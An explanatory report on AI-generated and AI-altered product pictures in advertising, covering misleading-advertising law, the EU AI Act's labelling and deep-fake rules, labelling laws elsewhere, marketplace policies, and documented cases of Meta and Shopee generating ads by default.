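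A shopper may expect the oven glove to be in the parcel because it is made of the same blue fabric and hangs from the same hook, so it looks like half of a set. The saucepan on the stove behind it is unlikely to create that expectation. Text can help more here than it can with the worktop. "Glove not included", printed clearly next to the picture, clarifies something the picture leaves uncertain, whereas "70 cm" contradicts what the other picture shows.

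Putting an apron on a generated woman implies that it would look much the same on a real woman of her build. But where the hem falls and how the ties cross at the back are made up. Sellers often state a model's height and the size she is wearing, but a generated woman has no height, so any number would be invented. Photographers have long pinned clothes to make them fit models better, and shoppers may allow for that.

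If the seller tried the apron on someone of similar build and found that it looked the same, the picture would probably be lawful in the EU, where Article 6 doesn't list how a picture was made. In the United States, the seller would have to distinguish the picture from the undisclosed sandpaper substitute in the Colgate-Palmolive case. The seller's best argument is that a picture of someone wearing an apron isn't a test. A seller who never tried the apron on anyone would have no evidence for the fit.

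The last picture shows a generated cook beside a pan of splattering tomato sauce. Her apron is covered in drops, but the shirt underneath is still white. This implies that the apron stops sauce from soaking through, a performance claim that the seller needs a test to support, just as a skincare company does for an "after" photograph. This apron would fail that test. If the seller switched to a waterproof fabric that passed, the picture might still imply that a real cook had got this result. NAD's position covers a generated cook who talks about her experience. Whether it also covers a silent one in a still picture is arguable, since shoppers might see her as an illustration rather than as someone vouching for the apron.

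### Exaggeration that nobody takes literally

Puffery is lawful in the United States and the EU, and the British code allows it if it doesn't materially mislead. For example, a picture of an astronaut in the blue apron frying eggs on the moon makes no serious claim about where the apron works.

This defence depends on shoppers recognizing the exaggeration, which photorealistic images can make hard. The Wuffy ad looked like real footage, and its voice-over confirmed what the images showed. If it had been a cartoon, viewers would have known that the puppy's behaviour was partly a joke. Common sense didn't help viewers much either, because what household robots can do keeps changing. Merriman told ITV News that she had thought the dogs in the video were exactly what she wanted.

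An AI-generated picture can mislead customers even when it has visible errors. *Restaurants have been serving up fake food ads for decades* (Sataua, 2026) describes pictures of sandwiches with identical holes, and melted cheese with no obvious beginning or end. A customer can tell that software made such a picture, but may still believe that the real sandwich has that much filling.

An optimizer's records could help distinguish puffery from deception, but click figures alone wouldn't be enough. The astronaut picture might get more clicks than a plain photo because it is funny. Reasons for returns would be better evidence. If buyers who saw the apron reaching from the worktop to the floor often returned it as "shorter than expected", and buyers who saw the plain photo rarely did, the first group evidently believed the picture showed the apron's real length.

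### When the picture fits most aprons but not the one delivered

A picture can accurately show the typical item but not the one a buyer receives. Tushnet told Sataua that a food image could be deceptive if reasonable consumers would take it as a claim about the food's composition or quality. An image that only shows "the general kind of thing" a customer will get probably isn't deceptive. A picture of a club sandwich on a deli's sign may pass this test even if each sandwich looks a little different.

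How closely shoppers expect a product to match its picture depends on what they are buying. They expect factory-made aprons to be practically identical. They expect some variation in hand-dyed aprons, so a picture of an average one is fair, but a picture of the best one in the batch is not. A picture of a used apron represents that particular apron, so a generated version that leaves out its scorch mark is false, even if most used aprons don't have one.

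The typical item can also change after the seller has approved the picture. A factory might switch to a thinner cloth while the optimizer keeps showing a picture that was accurate last month. The FTC and UCPD tests generally don't depend on whether the seller intended to mislead, so the picture becomes misleading once the new aprons ship. A buyer in the EU may have a contract claim even if the advertising was fair and only her apron is below standard.

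It makes sense to judge an image of an AI-generated user against the results most buyers get in ordinary use. FTC guidance treats a customer's testimonial as implying that buyers will generally get a similar result, unless the ad makes clear what they can expect. An advertiser that picks a real customer with unusually good results is still limited to results someone got, but it can show a generated user with any result it likes.

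### Whose understanding counts when shoppers see different pictures?

When an optimizer shows different pictures to different people, whether a picture is misleading can depend on which people are counted. Suppose 100,000 shoppers see ads for the apron. The optimizer shows the picture with the linen-like texture to 10,000 of them, selected because they rarely zoom in, and 6,000 of those believe the apron is linen. That is 6% of everyone who saw an ad but 60% of the people who saw that picture.

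The choice of audience could decide a Lanham Act case, because American courts have often accepted surveys in which about 20% of the relevant audience was misled. The seller would want to count all 100,000 shoppers, and a competitor would want to count only the 10,000 who saw the picture. The competitor has the better argument, because the picture could not have misled shoppers who never saw it.

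Even then, an authority has to decide how careful those 10,000 people should have been. An average shopper might have read "polyester" in the description, while the average member of this group would not have. If the authority judged the ad separately for each person who saw it, as the European Commission's guidance suggests it might, the same picture could be unlawful for 6,000 of them and lawful for the rest.

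The group is the most workable of these standards. Judging by the average of all shoppers would let software direct misleading pictures to the people least likely to notice. Judging by each individual would make a seller responsible for misreadings nobody could predict, such as one shopper's belief that all blue cloth is denim. It would also be a poor basis for a ban, because the authority would have to know what each viewer believed.

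The wording of the rules gives little support to a seller who objects that nobody aimed the picture at a group because software sorted the shoppers on its own. The FTC's 1983 policy letter applies a group's perspective when a practice "affects or is directed primarily to" that group, so the effect may be enough. Article 5 of the UCPD refers only to practices directed at a group, but its main rule on groups doesn't mention intention or foresight. The separate rule for vulnerable consumers does require that the trader could reasonably have foreseen the effect, and the drafters could have included the same condition in the main rule if they had wanted it there. No court appears to have decided the point for groups that software created.

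Personalized pictures also make it harder to connect complaints. All twenty-two people who complained about Wuffy challenged the same video. If each had seen a different one, most of their complaints might have looked to the ASA like a single buyer's disappointment. The ASA's standard order, that an ad must not appear again "in the form complained of", would also have covered only one version at a time. It gave WiggyDog a broader instruction about future ads as well, and that kind of order would make more sense for an optimizer that can produce a slightly different puppy the next day.

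### How strict should the line be?

Under a strict rule, a seller could invent the surroundings but would have to show the product exactly as it is. Sellers could easily check this, because they can compare the real apron with the picture in a minute, while online shoppers can't. A strict rule would also deal with changes that are harmless separately but not together. An optimizer could make an apron look slightly bluer, then longer, then thicker, because each change brought a few more clicks, until the picture effectively showed a different apron. Sellers with accurate pictures would lose customers to the seller using the altered one.

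One argument for tolerance is that most shoppers already know advertising flatters. One person in the News On Japan report was content as long as the food "isn't too different from the picture". Restaurant owners in the same report said that a designer could take two weeks over a menu that AI produces in under five minutes. Sataua describes a couple in San Francisco who used AI pictures temporarily while opening their first restaurant and looking after three small children. If the law banned every departure from the product, large companies could pay for better photography, but small ones might be left with dim photos that make good food look bad.

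The argument about cost supports using cheap pictures, but not inaccurate ones. The takoyaki restaurant saves as much time and money as its competitors and still makes sure the number of pieces is right. The argument about expectations is better, but it works only if shoppers know how much a picture exaggerates. Shoppers who have bought burgers before can guess that one will arrive flatter than it looks on the menu, but they can't guess that software has added 20 cm to an apron.

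A strict rule therefore makes sense for size, contents, materials and performance, which sellers can usually check but shoppers can't before paying. Tolerance for flattering lighting, scenery and mood does shoppers very little harm. Texture and fit remain difficult because buyers care about both, and there is no simple way to measure whether a picture makes cloth look softer than it is.

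## Does labelling a picture as AI-generated make it lawful?

Labelling a picture as AI-generated doesn't make it lawful if it misleads shoppers about the product. Shoppers can learn from the label that software made the picture, but not whether the picture matches what they will receive. If a seller adds "AI-generated" to the picture of the 30 cm bag beside an undersized cup, the bag still looks 48 cm wide. Suppose another seller generates a picture of the same bag, checks its size and clasp against the real one, and publishes it without a label. Shoppers may mistake the picture for a photograph, but the bag they receive will match it.

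The first seller could argue that the label warns shoppers not to trust the details. The label does give them a reason to be careful, but it doesn't tell them which detail is wrong. Many shoppers would probably guess that software had added the café and left the bag unchanged. In *AI Transparency Won't Build Trust Unless It Solves the Right Problem*, Tracy Adams of the Advertising Research Foundation similarly argues that a notice saying only "AI was used" can fail to address the real trust problem.

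A label can correct a false belief about how a picture was made. In the Colgate-Palmolive case, viewers wrongly believed they were watching a razor shave real sandpaper. A clear notice that the scene was a simulation could have corrected that belief, but it couldn't have supported a claim about how fast the cream worked. *AI-Generated Advertising* (2026), by the American law firm Loeb & Loeb, finds the case for disclosure much stronger when an advertiser uses AI visuals to support a specific claim, such as that a product removes more stains. Even with a disclosure, the advertiser would still need evidence that the claim is true.

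According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026), a label should not affect decisions about whether content is illegal under other laws, and the duty to label doesn't permit misleading advertising. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the AI Act itself has a recital to the same effect.

### What the EU AI Act requires

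Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, gives different duties to providers and deployers of AI systems. A provider, which puts an AI system on the market under its own name, must make sure that the system's images carry a machine-readable mark identifying them as AI-generated. A deployer, which uses the system professionally, must visibly disclose any deep fake it makes. If a seller generates a picture of a bag in Google's Asset Studio, Google is the provider and the seller is normally the deployer. The seller can't rely on Google's mark to disclose a deep fake, because shoppers can't see it.

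The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed part of the marking duty just before that duty took effect. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. That period has now ended, as Jarovsky (2026) pointed out on the day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The extension never applied to newer systems or to visible labels. However, deployers don't have to label deep fakes they generated before 2 August, so under the AI Act an optimizer can still show an unlabelled picture from July.

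Small edits don't need a machine-readable mark. The Commission's examples include minor colour corrections, sharpening and deleting a background. Inserting or replacing an object needs one if it changes the meaning of the picture. A picture with a generated café behind the bag would probably need the mark because the software has created new content, even if the seller doesn't have to add a visible label.

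Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two, so a shop with a turnover of €400,000 could be fined at most €12,000.

### When a product picture counts as a deep fake

In everyday speech, a deep fake is usually a forged video of a real person. The AI Act's definition also covers objects and places, and the Commission divides it into four criteria:

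1. The picture closely resembles its subject.
2. The subject exists, or plausibly could.
3. The subject is a person, object, place, entity (such as an animal) or event.
4. The picture would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful.

A realistic picture of a handbag easily meets the first three criteria. Consumer goods count as objects, and a bag that no factory makes still qualifies because it could exist. A picture of a dragon carrying the bag would fail the second criterion.

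Most disputes will therefore be about the fourth. One of the Commission's examples of a deep fake is an AI-generated product image that can mislead people about the product's appearance, characteristics or use, for instance by making it "more appealing or with improved quality than in real life". A real car on an AI-generated background isn't a deep fake, as long as the ad is unlikely to mislead people about the car. The Commission also expects replacing a background for clearly aesthetic purposes, or rescaling an image, to have little effect on how people see a product. A seller couldn't easily use the remark about rescaling to defend the oversized bag, because resizing a whole picture keeps the bag and the cup in proportion.

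The seller's intentions don't matter. If an optimizer settles on a picture that makes the bag's leather look thicker than it is, the picture can be a deep fake even if nobody meant to mislead anyone. The Commission also doesn't use the average person as its standard. If children, elderly people or others who know little about AI are likely to see the picture, it may be enough that it would fool them.

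According to a footnote, this test is separate from the UCPD's test for deception. A picture can need a label without being misleading advertising, and to stop it as misleading, an authority must still prove that it misleads under consumer law. The table applies both sets of rules to pictures of the 30 cm bag.

| Picture | Visible AI label needed in the EU? | Lawful under the UCPD? |
|---|---|---|
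| Photo with AI-corrected lighting | No | Yes, if the colour is right |
| Photo on a generated café table, with a normal cup | No | Yes |
| The same scene with an undersized cup | Probably | No, even with a label |
| Bag redrawn with slightly glossier leather | Probably | Arguable |
| Accurate bag on a generated woman's shoulder | Probably | Yes, if the size and fit are right |
| Photo retouched without AI so that the bag looks bigger | No | No |

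The product pictures that need a label are largely those that consumer law may already prohibit. A seller who decides that a picture could mislead shoppers about the product has more reason to drop it than to label it. The label adds most when a picture flatters the product within lawful limits or includes a generated person. For example, the Commission lists a realistic synthetic influencer testing a real product among the deep fakes that need a standard label, though such a video might show the product accurately.

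The law is less clear on whether a fully AI-generated but accurate picture of the bag needs a label. The Commission considers how content was created when judging its authenticity, so a generated close-up that passes for a photograph could fall within the definition. But its product example concerns images that mislead people about the product, which suggests that accurate images are exempt. Until a court decides, a cautious seller would add the label.

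### Who has to add the label

The deployer is whoever takes responsibility for deciding to use an AI system and how to use it. It doesn't need technical control of the software. If an advertising agency generates the picture of the bag, the deployer is normally the agency, not its individual designers. A client that "merely commissions" the ad, without controlling whether or how the agency uses AI, isn't a deployer. A bag maker that tells its agency to replace a photo shoot with generated pictures does more than commission the ad, and might be a deployer.

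This gives brands a reason not to ask how their agency made a picture. If they never find out, they have no duty to label it, but they may have one if they help write the prompts. Not knowing helps them less against a claim that the picture is misleading, because the UCPD's main test doesn't depend on who used the AI.

A shop that receives finished pictures from its supplier isn't a deployer either, if it had no say in the use of AI. The supplier is the deployer, even if it is outside the EU, as long as it foresees that people in the EU will see the pictures. If a small online shop sells goods straight from an overseas factory, an authority might therefore have to pursue the factory over a missing label. Someone who generates a picture to sell her old bag would normally be exempt, because the AI Act doesn't impose these duties on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes.

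Platforms that only distribute an ad are not deployers, though the Commission encourages them to preserve labels. But a platform can be a deployer if it uses AI for its own professional purposes, such as making marketing pictures. A case like the altered Van Rysel bicycle would be harder to classify if it happened in the EU today. If Meta switched on the tool by default, as the retailer said, it did more than distribute the picture and arguably decided to use AI. Meta could reply that its terms leave the review to the advertiser. The Commission's examples of deployers don't include a business whose ads a platform alters by default.

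### What counts as a label

Shoppers must be able to notice the label by the time they first see the picture, without special software or extra steps. A notice in the terms of use or under layers of menus isn't enough. According to ContentGrip's *Meta adds AI ad labels as synthetic creative becomes routine*, Meta puts its AI disclosure inside an ad's information menu. An advertiser who relied on that alone would be taking a risk.

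The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives more detail on labelling. According to *When marketing meets GenAI*, a guide for advertisers by the law firm Bird & Bird, the label on a picture must include the letters "AI" and remain visible against any background. The code encourages advertisers to add whether AI generated the picture or only modified it, but doesn't require this. In a video, the label should appear at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals. The code also offers an optional icon in three versions.

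Signing the code gives a business a recognized way to show that it complies. The European Commission counted 266 signatories by 18 November 2026, and 219 of them had signed the section for deployers. The signatories include the luxury brand Bulgari and the German department store Breuninger. Amazon, H&M, Inditex and IKEA were not on the list, but they can comply in other ways.

The AI Act has a lighter rule for evidently artistic, creative or fictional works, which lets deployers place the disclosure where it won't spoil the work. The law firm Reed Smith thinks advertising is unlikely ever to qualify, although the Commission allows that it might in specific situations. Reed Smith also warns that a missing label could be a misleading omission under consumer law. On that view, a seller who left out the label could break both the AI Act and consumer law, even if the picture showed the bag accurately.

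### The retailers' objection

Before the rules took effect, retailers argued that they would have to label too much. EuroCommerce, whose members include Amazon, H&M, Inditex and IKEA, asked the Commission in June 2026 to exempt AI-generated ads that aren't intended to mislead. Its examples were a generated living room that shows off a sofa and enhanced product pictures (Reid, 2026, *AI-generated ads should be exempt from EU transparency rules, retail association says*). It feared that labels on "a very large share of AI-assisted content" would lose their value to shoppers. Generated pictures also save retailers money, and Zalando, a German online retailer, said that AI had cut its content production costs by 90%.

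EuroCommerce (2026) also pointed to the glossary of an EU staff document, which defines deep fakes more narrowly, as images and audio altered to make people appear to do or say things they didn't. That is closer to the everyday meaning, but the AI Act's own definition expressly covers objects and places, and a glossary can't override it.

The Commission accepted part of the objection. Startmag's *AI, here is how the EU watered down the rules on labels* reports that the draft guidelines exempted only extending a background or changing its details, while the final version also exempts replacing a background for aesthetic purposes. The Commission wanted to avoid "labelling fatigue", in which people see so many labels that they stop paying attention. A photo of a sofa with a generated living room as its background therefore needs no label unless the room misleads people about the sofa, for example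 by making a two-seater look big enough for four.

The Commission refused, for good reasons, to exempt ads merely because the advertiser meant well. The Act's definition depends on how the content appears, not on what anyone intended. An exemption for good intentions would also have covered many of the misleading pictures that an optimizer selects without anyone looking at them. The retailers' point about label fatigue is more convincing. If half the pictures in a shop had the same label, the label would not help shoppers find the few that misrepresent a product.

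### Labelling laws outside the EU

Since 9 June 2026, New York has required anyone who produces or creates an ad to disclose conspicuously that it contains a "synthetic performer", if they know that it does. A synthetic performer is an AI-made figure who seems to be a human performer but isn't recognizable as any particular real person. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Loeb & Loeb (2026) describes the law as applying to video ads, but the law's definition also includes the term "visual performance", so it might cover a still picture of a generated woman modelling the bag. A generated picture of the bag alone needs no disclosure under this law, however inaccurate it is.

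The requirement of actual knowledge matters for automated ads. A seller who asks for an AI-generated model knows that the ad contains one, but a seller whose platform adds a generated person to some variants might not know until someone points it out.

California's rule on property advertising comes closest to helping buyers check a picture. Since January 2026, estate agents who use a digitally altered image of a property have had to say so on or next to the image and give a link or QR code to the original. The rule covers changes to things like furniture, flooring, walls and the view from a window, whether or not the agent used AI. It exempts ordinary adjustments to lighting, colour and cropping that don't change how the property is represented.

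A buyer who sees the original can see that the garden is bare or that a power line crosses the view. A similar rule for online shops would let a shopper compare the café picture with the seller's first photo of the bag. She could then see that the clasp was different, though she would still need the dimensions to judge the size. The rule wouldn't work for products the seller had never photographed.

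China requires labels on a much wider range of content. Under rules in force since September 2025, companies that offer AI generation services must add hidden labels to their output and visible ones to content that might confuse the public, including realistic images. People who post AI-generated content must declare it. Platforms must check uploads for hidden labels and add a notice if they find one or see other signs of AI. These duties apply whether or not a picture misrepresents a product, so they avoid the odd overlap in the EU's rules. But complaints have continued, judging by the China Youth Daily survey more than a year later. Its results don't show how many of the pictures people had in mind were labelled.

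South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires businesses that provide generative AI to identify its output as AI-generated. An advertiser who only uses such a service to make a picture is generally a user under the act and has no such duty. In December 2025, after a wave of ads in which fake experts promoted food and medicines, the government announced plans to separately require people who post AI-made ads to label them.

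The American advertising industry has a voluntary standard for when to tell consumers about AI. The framework published by IAB (2026), a trade association for online advertising, calls for disclosure only if AI shapes an ad in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer about authenticity, identity or representation. For product pictures, this standard has the same problem as the EU's rules. If an image could mislead a reasonable shopper about the size of a bag, the FTC may consider it deceptive even with a label.

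### How often advertisers disclose AI

The largest audit so far suggests advertisers on Facebook and Instagram almost never mention AI in the text of their ads. In September 2026, Resemble AI, a company that sells software for detecting AI-made media, searched Meta's public ad archive for 509 companies in 26 industries. Its software flagged 3,379 of 37,768 images and videos (8.9%) as AI-generated or manipulated. Only two of the flagged files came from ads whose text mentioned AI (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*).

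The company has a commercial interest in finding a problem, and its count depends on its own detector. If the detector wrongly flagged 2% of genuine files, about 700 of the 3,379 flagged files would be mistakes. That would change the estimate of how common AI is in ads but would barely affect the finding about disclosure. Even if nine in ten flags were wrong, only two of the roughly 340 remaining files would have a disclosure.

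The audit doesn't show that the other advertisers broke the law. Resemble AI counted mentions in the ad text, which would miss an "AI" label inside the picture or in Meta's information menu. The company couldn't establish where most of the ads had run, so some may have been outside the reach of both New York and EU law. Some of the files may also date from before August, or contain only a new background that needs no label. The most relevant finding is that 70% of the AI-made files the company sorted by style were photorealistic, since viewers are most likely to mistake those for photographs.

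Resemble AI checked 971 files for provenance metadata, a record of a file's origin stored with the file, and found it in none of them. In September many providers still had time to introduce machine-readable marks, and platforms often remove metadata when they process uploads. Repeating the audit in 2027 would better test whether the marks reach the published ad.

When Advertiser Perceptions (2026) surveyed 303 advertising professionals in January, only 17% said that they should disclose AI every time. In an IAB survey cited in EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI disclosure pact will reel in AI slop*, 57% of American consumers wanted advertisers to disclose AI-generated video, compared with 48% of advertisers.

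### What labels do to trust and clicks

Labels would matter less if shoppers could recognize generated pictures without them. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of art, found that people tend to credit the works they like to humans, whatever their real source. The study also notes that common advice is to look for defects such as malformed hands, which helps little once someone has removed them. If the same holds for advertising, an optimizer makes recognition harder, because it keeps the pictures that appeal to people most. But the study didn't test ads, and choosing a bag differs from judging a painting.

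People may draw the wrong conclusion from a label. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI-generated images. But the labels also made people more sceptical of true claims with labelled images, and more receptive to false claims with human-made images. Labels might similarly lead shoppers to distrust an accurate AI-generated picture of a bag and to trust a photo retouched by hand to make the bag look bigger. The experiment concerned misinformation, so the effect on shoppers could be weaker or stronger.

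Labels can also damage trust in whoever uses them. *Unspectacular Feed* cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted others less after learning that they had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) summarizes earlier research in which people understood "AI Generated" as a description of how content was made but took "Deepfake" to mean that it was intentionally misleading. EU sellers can avoid the word "Deepfake", since the label needs only the letters "AI".

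The evidence on whether AI labels make ads less effective is mixed. The research company MediaScience tested four kinds of label on video ads with 900 Americans and found no significant decline in brand choice, memory of the ad or attitudes to the brand, according to EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn’t the problem for most consumers*. The test may have been too small to detect a moderate effect. If the participants were split evenly among the four labels and an unlabelled version, each group had 180 people, and a fall in brand choice from 50% to 41% wouldn't have been statistically significant. Research from NYU Stern and Emory University, cited in *Future of Marketing Briefing*, found that disclosure can reduce an ad's effectiveness by up to 31.5%, though the usual loss may be much smaller.

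Even a moderate loss of clicks could change which picture an optimizer selects. In the earlier example, the picture that exaggerated the bag's size had a click-through rate of 2.6%, against 2.0% for the accurate one. If a label cut the first rate by 31.5%, to about 1.8%, the optimizer would select the accurate picture, provided that the accurate one needed no label. But if the optimizer also controlled whether the label appeared, it would learn to omit the label.

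## What do advertising platforms and marketplaces require, and what do they generate themselves?

Advertising platforms and marketplaces generally require sellers to show their products accurately, and several also require a label or a hidden tag on AI-generated pictures. These companies also generate product pictures and videos, sometimes by default, and their terms usually leave the seller responsible for the result.

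### What sellers have to do

Shopee, a marketplace that operates across Southeast Asia, has an unusually specific rule for its short-video service, Shopee Video. It prohibits AI-generated content that adds features a product doesn't have or alters its "colour, size, material, shape, weight, or design" (Shopee, 2026). An AI-generated video that made the 30 cm handbag look 48 cm wide would break this rule even if it carried an AI label.

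The May 2026 version of Shopee's guidelines had the same rule on accuracy but did not require a label. Since 1 August, creators have had to switch on an "AI-generated" label before they publish. If the label is missing, Shopee removes the video and gives the creator three penalty points. From four points, Shopee stops recommending the creator's videos, and at 15 it permanently bans the creator from posting. Points return to zero every quarter, so a creator could post four unlabelled videos each quarter, for 12 points, without reaching the 15-point ban. The guidelines set no fixed number of points for a misleading picture, though Shopee can withdraw commissions or block an account for any violation.

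Google relies on hidden tags to identify AI-generated images in Merchant Center, the service shops use to send it product listings. Google's *AI-generated content* policy requires the images to contain this metadata and forbids sellers from removing it. A separate tag for composites with synthetic elements would suit a photographed bag on a generated café table.

TikTok Shop permits fully AI-generated product videos if creators add an on-screen disclosure and avoid false claims, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok Shop is filling with AI-generated product videos and avatars* (2026). In livestreams, sellers have had to speak to shoppers in real time since June 2026, which rules out AI-generated voices, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *TikTok bans AI-generated voices in shopping livestreams*. The livestream rule may also help with accuracy, because a shopper can ask a live presenter to hold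 a bag next to a ruler to show its size.

Meta adds an "AI info" label to ad images that advertisers have created or significantly edited with AI tools, whether Meta's own or another company's. Amazon's terms for Smart Commerce, a service for businesses in India, require sellers to confirm that they have reviewed all generated content and verified that it is correct.

| Company | Misleading product pictures | AI-generated pictures | Checks | Penalties |
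|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | General ban on deceptive ads | Meta adds an "AI info" label | Mostly automated ad review | Rejected ads, restricted accounts |
| Google Merchant Center | Picture must show the actual product | Hidden AI tag required | Mostly automated review of listings | Rejected products, suspended accounts |
| Amazon | Picture must match the product | Seller must verify the output (Smart Commerce, India) | AI and human moderators | Removed pictures or listings |
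| TikTok Shop | No false claims | On-screen disclosure, no AI voices in livestreams | AI and human moderators | Lost commission, removed content, bans |
| Shopee Video | No change to the product's features, size, colour or material | Creator must switch on a label | Creator declares the use of AI | Removed videos, penalty points, bans |

Most of these checks concern where a picture came from or whether the seller is honest, not whether the bag is as wide as it looks.

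### Which tools are on by default

Sellers start the process with Amazon's generators and most of Google's. Amazon's *Use our AI-powered Video Generator for sponsored ads* describes a tool that builds a video from a product's listing when the seller clicks a button. The seller can then edit the text, font and logo. Amazon doesn't mention any way to edit how the product looks, so a seller who notices an error, such as the wrong clasp on a necklace, may have to generate another video. Amazon also suggests generating several still images "to test shopper engagement".

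In Google's video tool for shops on Shopify, the seller chooses the product and a theme, according to Google's *About generating videos in Product Studio for Shopify*. Merchant Center can also alter pictures automatically, for instance by removing promotional text that covers a product, but Google's *Allow Merchant Center to improve your product images* describes this feature as off by default. By contrast, Performance Max, Google's automated ad system, crops pictures and rewrites text without a separate request, The Next Web reports.

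Shopee's Product Cover Optimiser generates a new main image from a seller's existing ones and shows it in search results and recommendations. According to *How to Use Product Cover Optimiser to Sell Better in Shopee* (Erra, 2025), a guide from the software company BigSeller, the tool was on by default for all sellers except those in Shopee Mall, the section for established brands. Sellers could preview the images and delete them or turn the tool off for a product, but those who didn't know about the setting had no reason to look for a preview.

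The guide recommends rotating several generated covers and keeping the one with the highest click-through rate. A seller who does this is optimizing for clicks by hand, and runs the same risk as an automated system of keeping a cover because it makes the product look better than it is.

A newer Shopee tool, Product AI Optimiser, asks sellers for a plain photo, size charts and details such as the material, then generates pictures with better backgrounds and highlighted selling points. Sellers can mark an inaccurate picture with a thumbs-down, according to *Shopee Malaysia Enhances Seller Tools with New Product AI Optimiser* (Erra, 2025). The tool's performance page shows traffic and sales from the altered listings, but Erra doesn't mention any figure for returns. InsiderPH's *Shopee AI tools help MSMEs streamline daily selling tasks* reports that the tool also recommends "high-performing images".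 Shopee therefore provides the image generator, helps sellers choose which images to use, and writes the rules on accuracy.

SHEIN runs its shop and may also be the seller. It may use AI to create or enhance product photos and videos, including those of its own-brand goods. For those goods, SHEIN can compare the images with the actual products and can't reasonably expect another seller to do so.

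### What the terms say about mistakes

In the terms for its AI tools, Shopee promises reasonable efforts to make AI-generated content accurate but gives no warranty that it is. Shopee may publish or change such content at any time, for any reason, and users agree that they will have no claim against it for doing so. A seller who uploads content made with another company's AI must label it and cover any legal costs that Shopee incurs because of it.

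The terms apply to buyers as well as sellers, and reliance on AI-generated content is "entirely at your own risk". Under these terms, a parent who bought a book because of a video that Shopee generated would have no grounds for complaint against Shopee if the book was quite different, though a court might not enforce them.

Meta also leaves the checking to advertisers, as it made clear in its statement after the Van Rysel bicycle ad. That is reasonable if advertisers see each picture before it runs, but several have said they didn't.

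### When Meta's tools replaced the advertiser's picture

The best-documented case is Snag Tights, the British clothing brand run by Brie Read. Snag uses models of many sizes and avoids generative AI in its advertising. Early in 2026, customers complained about ads with thinner models and an artificial sheen. Parisi (2026) reports in *Meta is auto-generating AI ads for its advertisers* that Meta had generated the ads from Snag's own pictures. One woman had three legs, and Read said the software had slimmed some models and replaced Black women with white ones.

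The thinner models were a bigger problem for buyers than the embarrassing third leg. A shopper who wears a large size wants to know how the tights fit a body like hers. If software makes the model thinner, the picture no longer shows her that, even if the colour is right.

Read said that Snag had opted out of every AI feature it could find, but that Meta was still altering 5% of the ads an advertiser ran. Meta spokesperson Simone Levien told Marketing Brew that the company runs AI tests on "a small share of ad impressions" to improve results, and that advertisers can opt out at any time in their account settings. Both statements may be true. Read described having to switch off AI features one by one for every new ad, while Levien described a setting for the whole account, which an advertiser could easily miss after turning off the features in each ad.

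Even if only 5% of a campaign's million impressions went to altered pictures, shoppers would see those pictures 50,000 times. In the earlier example, about 5,000 impressions of each bag picture were enough to show which got more clicks.

It is also unclear how long Meta stopped the tests. Parisi reports that Meta told Read in February that it had turned the feature off for all advertisers. Marketing Brew, in April, reported only that Meta had turned it off for Snag, and Levien described the tests as ongoing.

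Other advertisers have described similar problems:

- True Classic, a clothing company that mostly advertises to men aged 30 to 45, found that Meta had been running an AI-generated ad featuring a grandmother. Customers pointed it out after several days, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta Advantage+ is forcing unwanted AI creative on brands*.
- The shoe brand Kirruna got a model whose leg was twisted the wrong way round.
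- A company that builds patios got a stretched picture in which grass seemed to grow into the paving, its marketing agency told Marketing Brew.
- Abigail Hogue, a marketer, had photographed a Valentine's Day campaign herself. Meta's software warped the products and garbled the text, and friends accused her of posting "AI slop". The Next Web reports that she asked for a refund and was still waiting weeks later.

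In response to such complaints, a Meta spokesperson said that advertisers who use its full image generation feature can review the pictures before an ad runs. True Classic says it could not preview the generated image of the grandmother. The electric-bicycle company Lectric caught a generated ad showing a car flying through clouds before it ran, so at least some advertisers can review these ads in advance.

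Switching off Meta's AI ad features doesn't always work. Meghan Kelly, who runs the agency Formada Social, wrote that the features turned themselves back on when her staff copied an approved ad. Several agencies described the same bug to Business Insider, according to The Next Web's summary of its investigation. A Meta representative offered to check one agency's ads by hand before a big launch. According to the marketing agency Common Thread Collective, Meta sends no alert when its software modifies an ad, so advertisers have to compare the live version with their own files.

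These reports don't show how common the problem is. Business Insider interviewed eight advertisers and agency executives, while Meta says it has millions of satisfied users. Ashley Banks of Iced Media, an official agency partner of Meta and TikTok, told Parisi that she hadn't seen other ads go out without the advertiser's consent. But she confirmed that many AI features are on by default and that turning them off means unchecking "a lot of tiny menus".

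Most of the documented cases also involve visible errors, such as the twisted leg and the second pair of handlebars that customers noticed. Customers would not complain about a bag shown a few centimetres too wide, at least not until it arrived.

### The AI videos on Shopee and TikTok Shop

In March 2026 a Singaporean novelist saw her book *Ghost Hunters of Geylang* recommended on Shopee's home page. When she opened the product page, an AI-generated video began to play. In it, an invented woman described the book as a light-hearted adventure about children catching ghosts. The video also showed pages and illustrations that aren't in the book, dropped letters from the title and changed the sword on the cover into another object. The novel is a horror story for teenagers that deals with danger and trauma, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *人工智能宣传视频乱推销小说 作家忧误导读者砸自身招牌* (2026).

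The author told the newspaper that Shopee had never asked for her consent and that she hadn't known it would put AI videos on product pages. She worried that parents would buy the book for children too young for it and then leave bad reviews. She also feared that readers would think she had written the book with AI.

Her publisher, Epigram Books, reported the video to Shopee. When she checked again on 20 August, a second AI video had replaced it, showing the woman from the cover running barefoot down an unidentified street, with garbled captions. The second video was gone by the evening of 25 August. The author never received an explanation from Shopee. Five or six authors have told Epigram about similar experiences.

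Shopee probably made the videos, though this is an inference and not an admission by the company. The author attributed them to the platform, they appeared on its product pages, and its terms allow it to publish AI-generated content as it sees fit. An outside creator is less likely because a second AI video replaced the first after the publisher complained.

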